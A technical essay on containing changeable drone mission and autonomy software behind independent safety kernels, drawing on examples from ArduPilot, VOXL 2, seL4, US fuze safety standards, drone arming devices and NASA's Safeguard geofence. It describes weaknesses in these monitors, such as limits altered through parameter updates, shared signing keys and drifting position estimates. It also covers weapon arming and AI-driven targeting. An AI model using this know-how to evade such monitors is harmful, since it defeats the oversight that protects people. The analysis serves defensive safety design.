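A separate coprocessor doesn't provide a backup unless the firmware uses it. In an early exchange in *Help Understanding the Code*, an ArduPilot developer explained that the firmware did not yet use the coprocessor's failsafe. Failure handling ran on the main processor instead, on the assumption that timer functions there would keep running even if everything else stopped.

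All these reactions begin when the main processor stops sending messages or a pilot intervenes. As long as valid messages arrive, the coprocessor passes them on. The motion sensors and satellite receiver are on the main processor's side of the serial link, so the coprocessor cannot check whether the motor commands are taking the drone out of its area. In ASTM's F3269, *D*M is the set of conditions in which the monitor can detect trouble. Here it covers little more than a stopped main processor, and does not include a faulty guidance update that flies the drone smoothly across a boundary.

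Not all commands pass through the coprocessor. ArduPilot's *Autopilot Inputs and Outputs* explains that the AUX outputs come straight from the main processor. A payload release on one of them therefore bypasses the coprocessor, which violates Anderson's "always invoked" condition. Most small single-board autopilots have no coprocessor, and PX4 notes that some Pixhawk-series boards omit it to save space or reduce complexity. On boards that do have one, some builders move the motors to the AUX outputs for faster signals.

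The coprocessor also fails Anderson's "tamper-proof" condition, at least as ArduPilot uses it. The main firmware contains a copy of the coprocessor's firmware. At start-up it compares this copy with the version on the coprocessor and, if they differ, sends its copy over the serial link. Only replacing the small loader program that receives the update requires a separate programming tool. ArduPilot's *Forcing a flash of the IOMCU processor* confirms that installing new main firmware often updates the coprocessor too, though the update sometimes fails. This keeps the two programs compatible, which is useful for the coprocessor's actual purpose, but it also means that any release of the main firmware could change a limit stored on the coprocessor to restrain that firmware.

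### VOXL 2 and the source of its position

VOXL 2, a board from the drone-computer maker ModalAI, combines a flight controller and a companion computer. ModalAI's documentation, *VOXL SDK Software Safety* (August 2026), describes how the PX4 flight-control software runs on a dedicated signal processor, while cameras, computer vision, networking and autonomy features run on a separate processor under Linux. Both processors are on one Qualcomm chip. If a Linux service crashes or restarts, PX4 keeps flying the drone. ModalAI describes inputs from the autonomy software as advisory because PX4 treats them as commands or additional data and returns to its own flight modes if they stop. Autonomous behaviour is off by default, and a pilot can always take over.

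This is a good defence against a crash of the companion software, which is probably the most common problem with experimental perception code. It is weaker against companion software that keeps running but supplies wrong data. When a drone has no satellite signal, PX4 can use a position from visual-inertial odometry, which tracks features in camera images and combines their movement with motion sensor readings. This estimate almost certainly comes from the Linux side, because ModalAI places cameras and computer vision there and describes computer vision as an input to the flight controller, although it does not say explicitly which processor calculates the estimate.

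In a jammed area, a geofence on the signal processor would therefore depend on a position estimate from the Linux side. PX4 checks the health of this estimate. If the estimate degrades or disappears, PX4 falls back to altitude-controlled flight and finally to manual or stabilised flight. A slow drift is harder to detect because the estimate still appears healthy. If the error grows by 2% of the distance flown, it reaches 100 metres after 5 kilometres, twice the 50-metre margin in the earlier braking example. The drone could then be well outside the geofence even though PX4 was executing its geofence code correctly.

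ModalAI says that it uses classical algorithms for this position estimate and no machine learning in any flight-critical control. Its optional service for learned perception models is off by default and is not part of flight control. Classical algorithms make the estimate easier to test and remove one reason to change it often. However, the position source is still on the unprotected side of the partition, and a developer who replaces the visual odometry to cope with jamming changes what the geofence depends on.

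A program on the Linux side could also change a safety limit through PX4's settings, without altering any code on the signal processor. On VOXL 2, all of PX4's failsafe parameters are configurable, including the response to a lost radio link, and the geofence is optional. PX4 normally accepts parameter changes over MAVLink, the message protocol that ground stations and companion computers use, so the limits are exposed unless the builder blocks such changes. Anderson found the same flaw in the Burroughs 6700.

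Configurability is also useful, because a safe response depends on the aircraft and the mission. A builder could let operators choose the response to a lost radio link before take-off, then block all changes in flight so that the mission software cannot alter it.

### Separation by software on one chip

A second board adds weight and uses power, which matters on a small drone. This is one reason to separate the two sides with a hypervisor instead. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a Simplex system for neural networks on one AMD Zynq UltraScale+ chip, using a hypervisor called CLARE. They tested it on an inverted pendulum and a wheeled rover, so the results are more about the separation method than about flight.

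For the pendulum, the neural network ran under Linux on three cores with 2 GB of memory, while the safety monitor and the fallback ran under a small real-time operating system on one core with 256 MB. Linux had no direct access to the pendulum's sensors or motor. It received the measured state through one channel and returned a command through another, and software on the monitor's core determined whether to use that command. When someone pushed the pendulum and the network failed to steady it, the monitor switched to the fallback, which restored its balance.

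The monitor ran every 2 milliseconds and the control task every 4. Across 10,000 samples, the complete exchange with Linux, including the network's calculation, took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds. The slowest case left about 24 microseconds, or 0.6% of the control period, and a larger network could easily use that up. The monitor checks whether a fresh command has arrived, so a late command should trigger the fallback and reduce performance before it affects safety.

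Nesti and colleagues left the one-step prediction of the machine's state out of the monitor, partly because time and computing resources were tight, although they say a guarantee of stability requires it. They relied instead on a cautious estimate of the states from which the fallback could recover. In their tests, the pendulum never left the recoverable range within one step. Relying on those tests is reasonable in a laboratory, but it replaces part of the Simplex argument with test results.

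The rover had to follow a 20-metre corridor with two turns. The protected side controlled the motors and received distances from a laser scanner, while the Linux side had the camera and the neural network. As the rover neared a wall or obstacle, the protected side limited its speed to 1.5 metres a second, then to 1 metre a second. At the closest range, it stopped the rover until a human operator acknowledged the stop. When the researchers threw a cardboard box into the rover's path, the stop came within one 100-millisecond cycle. Communication mattered much less here than for the pendulum. More than 99% of round trips between the two sides took 10 microseconds or less.

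Nesti and colleagues then simulated an attack by doubling the network's speed commands, which had previously stayed within 1 metre a second. The protected side slowed the rover when it came too close to the walls, and the rover completed the course. However, the researchers had kept the side zones narrow because wider ones would have caused many false stops in a two-metre corridor. They justified this partly by saying that the network could not command more than 1 metre a second, a limit the simulated attack removed. The successful run at the higher speed is encouraging, but the width of the side zones still depends on an assumption about the software they are meant to contain.

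The rover also needed a larger protected side than the pendulum. The pendulum needed only one core and a small operating system, while the rover needed two cores and a stripped-down Linux with ROS 2, a widely used robotics framework, partly because the scanner and motors came with ROS 2 drivers. A bug in any of this code could affect the monitor, even if the hypervisor isolates the protected side well. A Linux system is also far larger than anything Anderson would have accepted as a kernel.

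The simulated attack did not try to break through the hypervisor. The High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which the US defence research agency DARPA started in 2012, included a tougher test of separation. Its aircraft were a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Engineers rebuilt parts of the aircraft's software on seL4, a microkernel with a machine-checked proof that its code matches its specification. Nesti and colleagues cite the work of Gerwin Klein and others with seL4 as one of their drone examples of separating trusted from untrusted software.

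In the helicopter test, DARPA gave professional attackers several weeks and much more access than an enemy would normally have. They started with control of part of the onboard computer system and tried to reach the flight-critical software from there. Published accounts, many of them by participants, report that they failed. This is strong evidence that a microkernel can contain hostile software on a real aircraft. It is weaker evidence that the protection would last through years of rapid updates, because the attackers faced a fixed configuration. seL4's formal proof assumes that the hardware works correctly, and it does not establish that a particular builder has given each program access to the right devices. If an update mistakenly gives the camera software access to the motor port, seL4 will allow that access.

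### Signed firmware and the people who sign it

Separation at run time does not control which software the chips load. Secure boot checks that software using a pair of cryptographic keys. The manufacturer calculates a short digest of the firmware and signs it with a private key. The drone holds the matching public key, or a digest of it, in memory that software cannot rewrite. At power-on, permanent start-up code checks the signature and runs the firmware only if the signature is valid. The same check can reject an unsigned update before installation, and a counter that only increases can prevent someone from reinstalling an old signed version with a known flaw.

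The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, combines these mechanisms with separate flight and mission computers in its Aegis controllers. *As Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Get Smarter, Can You Trust the Flight Controller?*, an article from the institute, also lists protected key storage and notes that a stolen key could undermine the whole arrangement. The article promotes the institute's products and contains no test results, so it is evidence that such designs exist but not of how well they resist attack.

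A valid signature shows who approved the firmware and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the firmware is safe. Secure boot will still run a signed geofence that has a plus or minus sign wrong in its braking formula. The firmware signature often doesn't cover parameters, because operators need to change them and builders therefore store them outside the signed image. A drone can then start with authentic firmware and a boundary that someone edited the day before. The builder can protect the boundary file by having the kernel require a separate signature on it, which adds a step before each mission.

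None of these mechanisms stops a developer who holds the signing keys and can rebuild both sides. Suppose a new guidance program flies faster and the geofence keeps stopping it. If the guidance program and the kernel share a build process and a signing key, the developer can shorten the safety margin in the next update, and the drone will accept it as genuine. Separate chips don't prevent this if both accept firmware from the same release, as they do when ArduPilot's main firmware updates the Pixhawk coprocessor.

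The kernel is protected from this developer only if the chip that runs it rejects the key for the mission software. A different person or organisation can hold the kernel's key, or the builder can make the kernel's memory permanently read-only. Brown recommended permanent memory in 1989, and fuze safety rules in effect require it by banning reprogrammable logic. Permanent memory gives stronger protection, but it also makes mistakes in the kernel harder to fix. If engineers find that the stored braking value is wrong for a heavier battery, they have to replace a chip on every drone. Someone with a separate key could correct the value in a single update, but could also weaken the limit when the mission team asks.

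## Independent arming controllers

Long before drones, weapons designers had to choose between permanent and correctable safety logic, and American fuze engineers chose permanent logic for the device that arms a munition. A fuze controls when a munition's main charge goes off. Its safe-and-arm device keeps the charge from going off in storage, in transport or near the people who launch it. This device is an arming controller under an older name, and probably the oldest fixed partition in weapons. In a missile that follows the US rules, the guidance software can change the flight path, but it cannot arm the warhead until the safe-and-arm device has independently detected a launch.

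### Two safety features and a delay

Fuzes of the First World War and earlier mostly relied on one safety mechanism, and their warheads were prone to going off by accident. By the Second World War, arming had to depend on two independent environments, according to Redington's *Proving Fuze Safety* (2024), a presentation by an Army fuze engineer. An environment is a physical condition the fuze can sense, such as launch acceleration or a shell's spin.

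The US military's design standard for fuzes, MIL-STD-1316, predates 1967 and reached its current revision, F, in 2017. Revision E, which Integrated Publishing reproduces online, already contains the main principles:

- The fuze has at least two independent safety features, each of which prevents accidental arming.
- These features respond to different environments, and designers avoid environments that the fuze may meet before launch.
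- At least one feature depends on sensing an environment after the munition first moves or after launch.
- A delay assures that the munition can reach a safe distance before it arms, in all the conditions for which the military has specified it.
- Nobody can arm the assembled fuze by hand.

An artillery shell that falls off a truck may receive a jolt similar to a launch, but it doesn't spin, so a safety feature that requires spin keeps it from arming.

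Integrated Publishing's *MIL-STD-1316E* also limits how often the safety system may fail. Before anyone deliberately starts the arming sequence, it may fail in at most one fuze in a million. Between that moment and safe separation, when the munition is far enough away, at most one fuze in a thousand may arm early.

To show that a design meets these limits, engineers draw a fault tree, which traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities that the two safety features fail, and *p*ₛ the probability that software sends a false signal to fire. If an accident needs all three and they are independent, its probability is

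*P* = *p*ₛ × *p*₁ × *p*₂.

Redington explains that Army guidance puts the failure probability of software on the order of 100%. With *p*ₛ = 1 and a one in 1,000 chance of failure for each feature, *P* is one in a million. The engineers don't have to analyse the software, because they already assume it fails, and no update can raise *p*ₛ above 1. For the same reason, Wan and colleagues' bound on a kernel's risk has no term for the mission software.

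The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. If one fuze in 100,000 has a manufacturing defect that disables both features, the total rises to about 11 in a million, well over the limit. Much of the detailed guidance on fuze electronics therefore deals with causes of failure that two features might share.

### Rules for the chips

Modern arming controllers use electronics for many of these decisions. The US Department of Defense's *Technical Manual for the Use of Logic Devices in Safety Features* (JOTP-051, 2012) covers everything from simple discrete logic to microcontrollers and programmable chips. It replaced a March 2011 manual without changing the requirements. *Evolving Requirements for the Use of Logic Devices* (Hughes, 2011) went through the earlier manual rule by rule for the Navy, so it still applies to the 2012 text.

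| Rule | Failure it prevents | A drone design likely to break it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can reprogram the device | An update or a fault rewrites the safety logic | An arming microcontroller that accepts new firmware from the flight controller |
| The least complex device that can practically do the job | The device enters a mode that its designers did not know about | An arming check that runs under Linux |
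| Dissimilar devices for at least two features, if all the features use logic | One design defect disables both | Two identical microcontrollers with the same code |
| Physical and functional partition between the features | A stray electrical path or a flipped bit affects both | Two checks that share one chip's memory |
| Full disclosure of every function in the device | A hidden function defeats the safety logic | A test port that still works after production |
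| Separate power, applied as late as practical (both recommended) | Trouble on another supply reaches the safety logic, or the device is live while people handle it | An arming board that runs off the motor battery as soon as the crew connects it |

The power rules are weaker than the others in the table because Hughes uses "should" for them and "shall" for the rest. Applying power late is still a simple and effective protection, since an electronic safe-and-arm device without power is safe regardless of its logic.

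The 2011 manual had already relaxed the rule that designers could use only logic devices whose configuration nobody could change. Chips with a fixed structure remain the preferred choice, but designers may use others if nobody can reprogram them and the conditions the fuze may encounter cannot alter them.

Some chips store their program as small electric charges, which can leak away. A fuze that uses such a chip must check this memory before relying on it, with a checksum of at least 16 bits, and a separate, dedicated device must compare the result. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so random corruption would escape the check about once in 65,536 cases. The ban on reprogramming remains necessary because someone who deliberately rewrites the memory can choose changes that leave the checksum the same.

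In *Take the Fuze Safety Design Quiz, Part I*, Lalbahadur (2018) asked an audience of fuze engineers whether a microcontroller may run the safety logic alone if it cannot be reprogrammed. The slides don't include the answers. If all the safety features are in that logic, the answer should be no, because one chip cannot provide two dissimilar devices. This matters for drones, where the natural low-cost design is a single small microcontroller running several checks.

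Designers should prefer independent timers for the arming delay, and no single failure may be able to cause early arming until near the end of the delay. The manual also allows another device to send the arming time to the fuze, with protection against transmission errors, but the shortest delay the hardware permits should be as long as practical. Mission software can then request a longer delay, but a corrupted or careless request cannot reduce it below the fixed minimum. A drone's geofence could handle editable parameters the same way.

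These rules are old by the standards of drone software but remain in force. The US Military's *Fuze Design, Safety Criteria for* (2023), a one-page notice, confirmed that revision F of MIL-STD-1316 was still valid. In *Joint Standardization Board Fuze / Initiation Systems*, Ostar-Exel and Picinic (2026) reported from the Army's fuze office in August 2026 that work on revision G had started. A first revision of JOTP-051 was in progress, but the 2012 text was still the published version. Their reasons for updating the standards include machine learning, new logic devices and unmanned munitions.

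### What counts as a launch for a drone

Firing a shell from a gun subjects it to forces that it hardly ever meets otherwise. But a small multirotor takes off gently, and a soldier picking it up and carrying it uphill can produce much the same acceleration and change in air pressure. Designers of its arming controller therefore have few environments to choose from that a fuze would meet only after launch.

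Revision E also allows the launch command to be treated as an environment, but only if the command irreversibly commits the munition to completing the launch. A multirotor, however, can hover for a minute and then land with its payload still attached and its crew walking towards it.

The fuze rules strongly discourage passing the flight controller's estimates of the drone's position, height and speed to the arming controller, although doing so would save sensors and weight. Janow, then chairman of the Army's fuze safety board, described the draft of the present revision in *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* (2012). The draft required designers to isolate the control of the safety features from other processes in the munition. If they could not, they would have to justify the exception to the reviewers, and any component that helped to enable a safety feature, including software,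 would count as part of the fuze and have to meet the standard. Lalbahadur's *US and NATO Fuzing Related Standards* later summarised the requirement as "Control of safety logic must be dedicated and isolated."

In one question from the 2018 quiz, a missile's guidance processor confirms to the fuze that an accelerometer has sensed the launch. According to the slide, this is not a valid arming environment, and one suggested reason is that the fuze does not sense the acceleration directly. That reason fits the isolation rule, because a software error can produce the same message as a real acceleration, and the fuze cannot distinguish them.

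For a drone this has an expensive consequence. Suppose that the flight controller tells the arming controller when the drone is 200 metres from its launch point. The satellite receiver's driver, the position estimator and the code that sends the message then belong to the fuze, and the standard applies to each of them. Developers who change the position estimator to cope with jamming would have changed the fuze. An arming controller with its own sensors costs more and weighs more, but it leaves them free to change the estimator as often as they like.

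Ostar-Exel and Picinic list JOTP-057, new US military guidelines for remotely controlled fuzes on armed drones, which are meant to make them recoverable as well as safe. They expected NATO to ratify a related standard, STANAG 4809, in September 2026.

### Arming devices on current drones

In January 2026, the Ukrainian manufacturer Vyriy announced Popcorn, an initiation board that controls when the payload may go off. Hubina, in *Ukrainian company Vyriy presents solutions for new drone application scenarios*, cites the company's claim of four stages of protection against uncontrolled activation. A mechanical safety physically breaks the detonator circuit during handling and transport. There is also an activation delay, and the operator's screen shows the board's status and the countdown. Vyriy says the board has formal approval for service, and dev.ua's *Miltech manufacturer Vyriy offered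 to "taste" its Popcorn* adds that the company now installs it in all its production drones.

The mechanical break protects the crew well because no software can close the circuit while the break is in place. However, someone removes it before take-off, and safety then depends on the delay and the other stages.

Both articles rely on Vyriy's press service and neither identifies all four stages, so one of the stages may involve sensing the flight. If none does, the board differs from the American principles in an important way, because a timer assures distance only if the drone is flying. If the motors fail after the crew starts the countdown, the delay can expire while the drone is still beside them. A fuze that has to sense a post-launch environment would not arm in that case.

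Popcorn also shows that an arming device can change because of what its users demand. Vyriy kept the core functions of an earlier board, Rico, and added detonation by remote command because combat brigades had asked for it. The delay also makes the board suitable for drones that land and wait for a target. Each addition may be well designed, but it is one more operation that a safety argument has to cover.

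A manufacturer could save more weight by putting flight control and arming on one circuit board, with a separate microcontroller for arming. The arming logic would then keep running if the flight software crashed. But the two chips would probably share a power supply, and a factory might program both from one software release. The separate microcontroller would be a reasonable start under the American rules, but it would not by itself provide two dissimilar safety features or prevent reprogramming.

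American companies also sell the arming device as a separate product. Military Times' *Vector, Nammo expand push to mass-produce armed drones* (2026) reports that the drone maker Vector supplies a high-voltage electronic safe-and-arm device as the interface between drone and munition. The US Army wants to standardise this interface through its Common Lethality Integration Kit (CLIK), a specification for attaching payloads to small drones. According to *Lethal unmanned aerial systems* (DiMartino, Sebasto and Kowal, 2025), CLIK defines the mechanical attachment, the power and data connection, and the safety-critical architecture between the ground station and the armed drone.

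A common interface lets the two sides of a partition change separately, as long as both still conform to it. ExecutiveGov's *Army DEVCOM Armaments Advances Plug-and-Play Drone Lethality* reports that Colonel Isaac Cuthbertson, who manages the Army's close combat systems, told an industry webinar in September 2026 that common interfaces keep a change to a sensor, drone or munition from forcing a redesign of the whole system. Companies at the webinar asked when the Army would select a standard interface and how it would make its safety review criteria consistent, so neither question was settled.

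Fuzes also take much longer to develop than mission software. In DefenseScoop's *Armaments consortium to help speed, standardize drone fuze production*, the head of an industry consortium said that modifying fuzes that have already passed safety checks might take 12 months, and that new types would be more complicated. Mission software in Ukraine reportedly changes within weeks or months.

The Army's own device for CLIK is the HEX electronic safe-and-arm device. Barth (2026), in *Drone Dominance 'R' Us*, reports that HEX arms step by step, guided by commands in the operator's goggles. It can also detect which warhead is attached and adapt its safety and firing parameters to suit. The Army uses HEX as its model for other CLIK devices and was still testing it in August 2026.

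Because HEX recognises the warhead, a soldier cannot forget to change a setting. But the safety parameters then depend on correct identification. If HEX misidentified a large warhead as a small one, it might allow arming too close to the crew. The Army's article does not explain where HEX gets the parameters. If HEX stores them permanently, it can serve only the warheads its designers knew about, and if each warhead supplies its own, HEX has to rely on outside data. With either method, a fixed minimum delay that suits the largest permitted warhead would limit the harm from a mistake.

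### XTEND's limited approval

The drone company XTEND says the Army's fuze safety board has approved its high-voltage safety and arming system for FPV attack drones, the small drones that pilots fly through video goggles. *JFB Announces XTEND Becomes First U.S. Company to Receive U.S. Army Safety* (2026), a March press release from JFB Construction Holdings, which has agreed to merge with XTEND, calls it a "limited operational assessment approval", but the subtitle calls the product the only US-approved safety component. XTEND had advertised the board's approval as early as November 2025. In August 2026, The Jerusalem Post still described the approval as limited, in a report based on the company's announcement. All these accounts come from XTEND or its partner, and none explains the limits.

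The March release also describes the system as "moving critical safety and arming functions into software". The company says the automated countdown and software-driven arming save preparation time and remove the need for separate payload specialists.

The release could describe a harmless change, in which XTEND's general drone software runs the countdown and displays the operator's instructions while an independent device keeps the payload safe whatever that software does. The fault tree would then meet the limit even if the software were assumed certain to fail. But the release could also mean that the safety features themselves are now software. MIL-STD-1316E does not forbid this, but it requires detailed analysis and testing of any software that directly controls or removes a safety feature. If that software were part of XTEND's regularly updated operating system, each update might invalidate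 the analysis.

XTEND also says that its system generates high voltage only when it carries out a command, which reduces the risk from stray currents. This is an advantage while people handle the drone, but it does not determine which conditions must be met before the system obeys the command.

### After the payload has armed

The failure limits in MIL-STD-1316 apply until safe separation, or until friendly forces no longer need protection. Ostar-Exel and Picinic's fuze timeline is divided in the same way, with fuze safety up to safe separation and target detection afterwards. An arming controller therefore mainly protects the launching crew and everyone who handles the munition before them. It gives little protection to people near the target, because the controller has correctly allowed the payload to arm by the time the drone reaches them.

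In the fault-tree formula, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are small before launch, so *P* is small even though *p*ₛ is 1. Once both safety features have detected a genuine launch and the delay has passed, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are effectively 1, so *P* = *p*ₛ. If the mission software wrongly attacks 2% of the tractors it sees, even a perfect arming controller won't reduce that rate.

In older designs, a human operator partly filled this gap. Kowal (2016), in *Picatinny patent for 'smart fuze' enables drone to attack improvised explosive devices*, described an Army drone fuze that the operator armed through the ground station after looking for a valid target. The fuze sent back a signal when it had generated its firing energy. If the video link lasts until impact, the operator can also steer away at the last moment.

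With terminal guidance, the operator permits arming earlier and the software determines what the drone hits, even though the arming controller is unchanged. The radio link often fails during the last stretch of flight, so the operator has to permit arming before then. If the tracker later jumps from the tank the operator chose to a civilian truck beside it, the payload is already armed and will detonate on contact with the truck.

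A further update might let the perception model find the target as well, and let the companion computer send the arming command when the model's confidence is high enough. The arming controller would receive the same message through the same interface. It would still wait for its launch environments and its delay, and its failure rates up to safe separation would still meet the standard's limits. An inspector who examined only the arming controller could not tell whether the system still required a human decision.

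*Picatinny's Army Fuze Safety Review Board provides safety behind the scenes* (Barth, 2026) reports that modern fuzes include artificial intelligence features for detecting targets. According to Janow, the draft standard requires the logic that controls arming to be dedicated to that purpose. The fuze's own software therefore has to be divided, with target detection on the changeable side, and it is no longer enough to describe a safe design as one in which the fuze is independent of the guidance software.

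The arming controller could also require each arming command to carry a cryptographic signature from the operator's control unit, made with a key that the drone's other computers do not hold. The mission software could then delay or lose a command, but could not forge one. This keeps the decision to arm with a person, as long as the control unit signs only when someone presses the switch. However, a drone that loses its link before the command arrives cannot attack, even though terminal guidance is meant to let it complete an attack without a link.

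The permission could also expire. If the drone had not struck within a set time, the arming controller would return the payload to a safe state, which would require only its own clock and a reversible arming design. Reversible arming dates back to at least 2015, when Lalbahadur's list of standards in preparation included one for networked munitions that operators can switch on and off by wireless command. If the permission lasted 20 seconds and the drone could not exceed 30 metres a second over the ground, it could strike only within 600 metres of where the arming controller received the command. The arming controller could enforce that limit through any number of software updates, but it could not control which vehicle within those 600 metres the drone hit.

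## Independent geofence and termination controllers

An arming permission that expires after 20 seconds limits how far an armed drone can fly, but only indirectly. A termination controller does this directly by measuring the drone's position and ending the flight if the drone is about to leave its permitted area. It can end the flight by cutting motor power or releasing a parachute, for example.

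Many commercial drones already have a geofence, but it typically runs on the flight controller and fails with it, according to *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*, by Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues. As an example of operators losing control of a drone, the paper cites an August 2010 test in which an MQ-8 Fire Scout, an American military helicopter drone, stopped responding to commands and entered protected airspace around Washington.

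### NASA's Safeguard

NASA's Langley Research Center developed Safeguard, a separate geofencing unit for small and midsize drones. *SAFEGUARD* (Young, Dill and colleagues, 2017) is the main account of its design and flight tests. Before a flight, the operator loads the boundaries as polygons, along with a few parameters that describe how the drone moves. The boundaries can define one region the drone must stay inside and many it must stay out of. In flight, Safeguard relies on its own satellite receiver, inertial sensors and altimeter, so it needs no data from the flight controller.

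Two methods determine whether the drone is inside a polygon. Ray casting draws a line outwards from the drone's position and counts the edges it crosses. An odd number means the drone is inside. The other method calculates the winding number, which is how many times the boundary runs around the drone. It is zero if the drone is outside. Running both methods protects against a mistake in either calculation, but they use the same position, so neither can detect an error in it.

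Safeguard works with three boundaries:

- The hard boundary is the limit that the drone must never cross.
- The terminate boundary is a distance *ε* short of the hard boundary, where *ε* is the furthest the drone could still travel after a termination.
- The warning boundary is *ρε* short of the hard boundary, where *ρ* is a number greater than 1 that the operator can adjust.

Safeguard recalculates *ε* throughout the flight, so the warning and terminate boundaries move inwards as the drone speeds up. When the drone reaches the warning boundary, Safeguard sends a signal to the flight controller or another system that can steer the drone away. The terminate signal travels on a separate line to a separate mechanism, because the flight controller may have failed by then.

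The first of the two published test scenarios covered only detection. Safeguard was not connected to the drone's other electronics, and the drone repeatedly crossed the edge of a rectangular region on the Langley campus. Young and colleagues found no false alarms or missed detections.

In the second scenario, the warning triggered a "bounce", in which the drone stopped and backed away. The flight plan took the drone along a road at 8 metres a second into a no-fly zone above an intersection. The drone bounced off the zone three times, getting closer on the later attempts because it was flying more slowly. The team then simulated a flight controller failure by having the drone ignore the warning. Safeguard sent the terminate signal in time to prevent a violation. To spare the drone, the team had the signal trigger a landing instead of cutting the power. A landing needs working motor control,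 so the test is good evidence for the signal but weaker evidence for what would happen after a real failure.

The team also developed the boundary calculations with formal methods, which means proving mathematically that an algorithm meets its specification. Dill and colleagues proved many of the core functions correct for numbers of unlimited precision, but a real processor rounds its numbers. To check the effect of rounding, they compared the code with the specification on 500 polygons with 200 test points each. Wherever the two disagreed, they checked that the point was very close to an edge. With a buffer of many metres, such a disagreement hardly matters. The proofs don't cover the position data, the wiring or the termination mechanism.

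Young and colleagues estimated that a rugged version could measure about 2.5 by 5 by 7.5 centimetres, weigh 230 grams and draw 300 milliamps. A delivery drone with a 2-kilogram payload could probably carry that extra weight, but a small attack drone would have to give up a large part of its battery or payload.

### What became of Safeguard

NASA next prepared Safeguard for a small-business competition planned for August 2020. *Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report* (2020) describes 48 flights totalling four hours. Geuther, Glaab and colleagues built a simple interface unit that used Safeguard's signal to fire an electronic wire cutter. They first had the unit switch on a light, then cut an unconnected wire, and finally cut the motor power of two drones in flight. In one of these flight tests, according to NASA's *Crashing into Safe Autonomous Flight*,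 the drone fell from nearly 30 metres into a safety net and was damaged but possibly repairable.

These two drops are better evidence for the terminate line than the 2017 simulated failure because they used the real mechanism. But the 48 flights are too few to estimate precisely how often Safeguard would end a flight without cause. Even if none of them had an unwanted termination, the true rate could still be as high as 6% per flight at 95% confidence.

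The preparations also showed how much position accuracy depends on where the satellite antennas are mounted. The team first mounted them on a lower payload tray, and moving them to the top of the drone made the position error several times smaller. A later upgrade that places a camera or battery over the antennas could undo this improvement without any change to Safeguard itself.

Between 2021 and 2023, NASA used Safeguard in a larger system that also monitored the battery, the radio link, satellite navigation and nearby obstacles. *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities* (Ancel, Moore and colleagues, 2024) reports 61 flights in which the system only recorded what it would have done and 54 in which it commanded the drone. Safeguard still predicted where the drone would land if it lost all power, but it responded by ordering the flight controller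 to land. This is less likely to damage the drone than a wire cutter, but Safeguard is then no longer fully independent, because a crashed flight controller cannot carry out the order.

NASA (2022) also invited companies to license the design, and NASA's *Technology Transfer Opportunity* (2024) repeated the offer, with a prototype that weighed about 450 grams. The licence doesn't include the software, so a company would have to write or buy its own and could not simply rely on NASA's verification of the original code. A patent followed in February 2025, titled *Assured geo-containment and conformance enforcement system for air, ground, and marine vehicles* (Dill, Smalling and colleagues, 2025).

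### How much space a termination needs

A multirotor that loses motor power keeps moving forwards while it falls. If we ignore drag and wind, the buffer *b* between the terminate boundary and the hard boundary has to be

*b* = *v*(*τ* + √(2*h*/*g*)) + *e*,

where *v* is the speed towards the boundary, *τ* the delay before the power goes off, *h* the height, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *e* the largest error in the measured position.

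A drone flying at 20 metres a second at a height of 100 metres takes 4.5 seconds to fall and travels 90 metres horizontally. A delay of 0.3 seconds adds 6 metres, and a position error of 5 metres brings the total to about 101 metres. If the drone must stay this distance, *b*, inside the edges of a square with sides of length *L*, it can use (1 − 2*b*/*L*)² of the area, which is 64% when the sides are 1 kilometre long.

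| Change to the example | Buffer | Usable share of a 1 km square |
|---|---|---|
| None (20 m/s, 100 m high, 5 m position error) | 101 m | 64% |
| Height of 25 m | 56 m | 79% |
| Speed of 30 m/s | 149 m | 49% |
| Position error of 100 m | 196 m | 37% |

If new mission software flies the drone faster, the usable area shrinks but safety is not reduced, provided that the controller calculates the buffer from the measured speed, as Safeguard does. Drag shortens the horizontal distance a drone covers as it falls in still air, but a tailwind can carry it further, so a real controller needs some allowance for wind. Young and colleagues considered using a cautious wind forecast and keeping the drone on the ground if the wind exceeded a threshold.

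Small sites leave little room for a safety margin. Geuther and colleagues had to fit a 50-metre-square flight area into a stadium, with about 27 metres to the nearest boundary. The drone could use at most a quarter of the enclosed area. They limited it to 5 metres a second and a height of 30 metres. By the formula, it could travel about 12 metres sideways as it fell, which leaves 15 metres for delay, wind and position error.

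The warning boundary can be fairly close to the terminate boundary. In the first example, each metre per second that the drone loses shortens the buffer by 4.8 metres. If the drone brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the terminate boundary recedes at 24 metres per second while the drone approaches at no more than 20, so the gap between them widens as soon as braking starts. A warning 10 metres before the terminate boundary gives the flight controller half a second to react, which is enough here. The operator can then keep *ρ* close to 1 and avoid many nuisance trips.

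### Jamming and the second source of position

As the earlier visual odometry example showed, a position error of 100 metres is realistic for a drone without satellite navigation. The buffer then has to be 196 metres, which reduces the usable share of the square from 64% to 37%. At the 2% drift in that example, the error reaches 400 metres after 20 kilometres, so the buffer has to be 496 metres and the usable area in the middle is about 7 metres across. If the controller kept its original 101-metre buffer, it could let the drone leave the square.

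Safeguard's designers expected satellite navigation to be unreliable near buildings, so they provided for a second source of position. For their tests they chose Locata, a network of small ground transmitters that works independently of GPS. An operator can install the transmitters in advance in a city or at an airport. This is seldom practical at a front line, where they would have to cover enemy-held ground and would be targets for jamming and artillery. NASA's 2024 notice mentions that a system could avoid relying on GPS alone but does not specify an alternative.

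Inertial sensors can cover a short gap. If an inexpensive accelerometer has a constant error of 0.05 metres per second squared, the position error is half of this times the square of the elapsed time, or 90 metres after one minute and 360 metres after two. Attitude errors usually increase the position error further.

The termination controller could instead have its own camera and a frozen copy of the visual navigation software, so that ordinary updates could not change the position estimate on which the limit depends. This would require a larger kernel with a more powerful processor, and the frozen copy will become less accurate than the developers' latest version. Using the latest version instead would save weight, but the controller would then depend on the software that the partition is supposed to contain.

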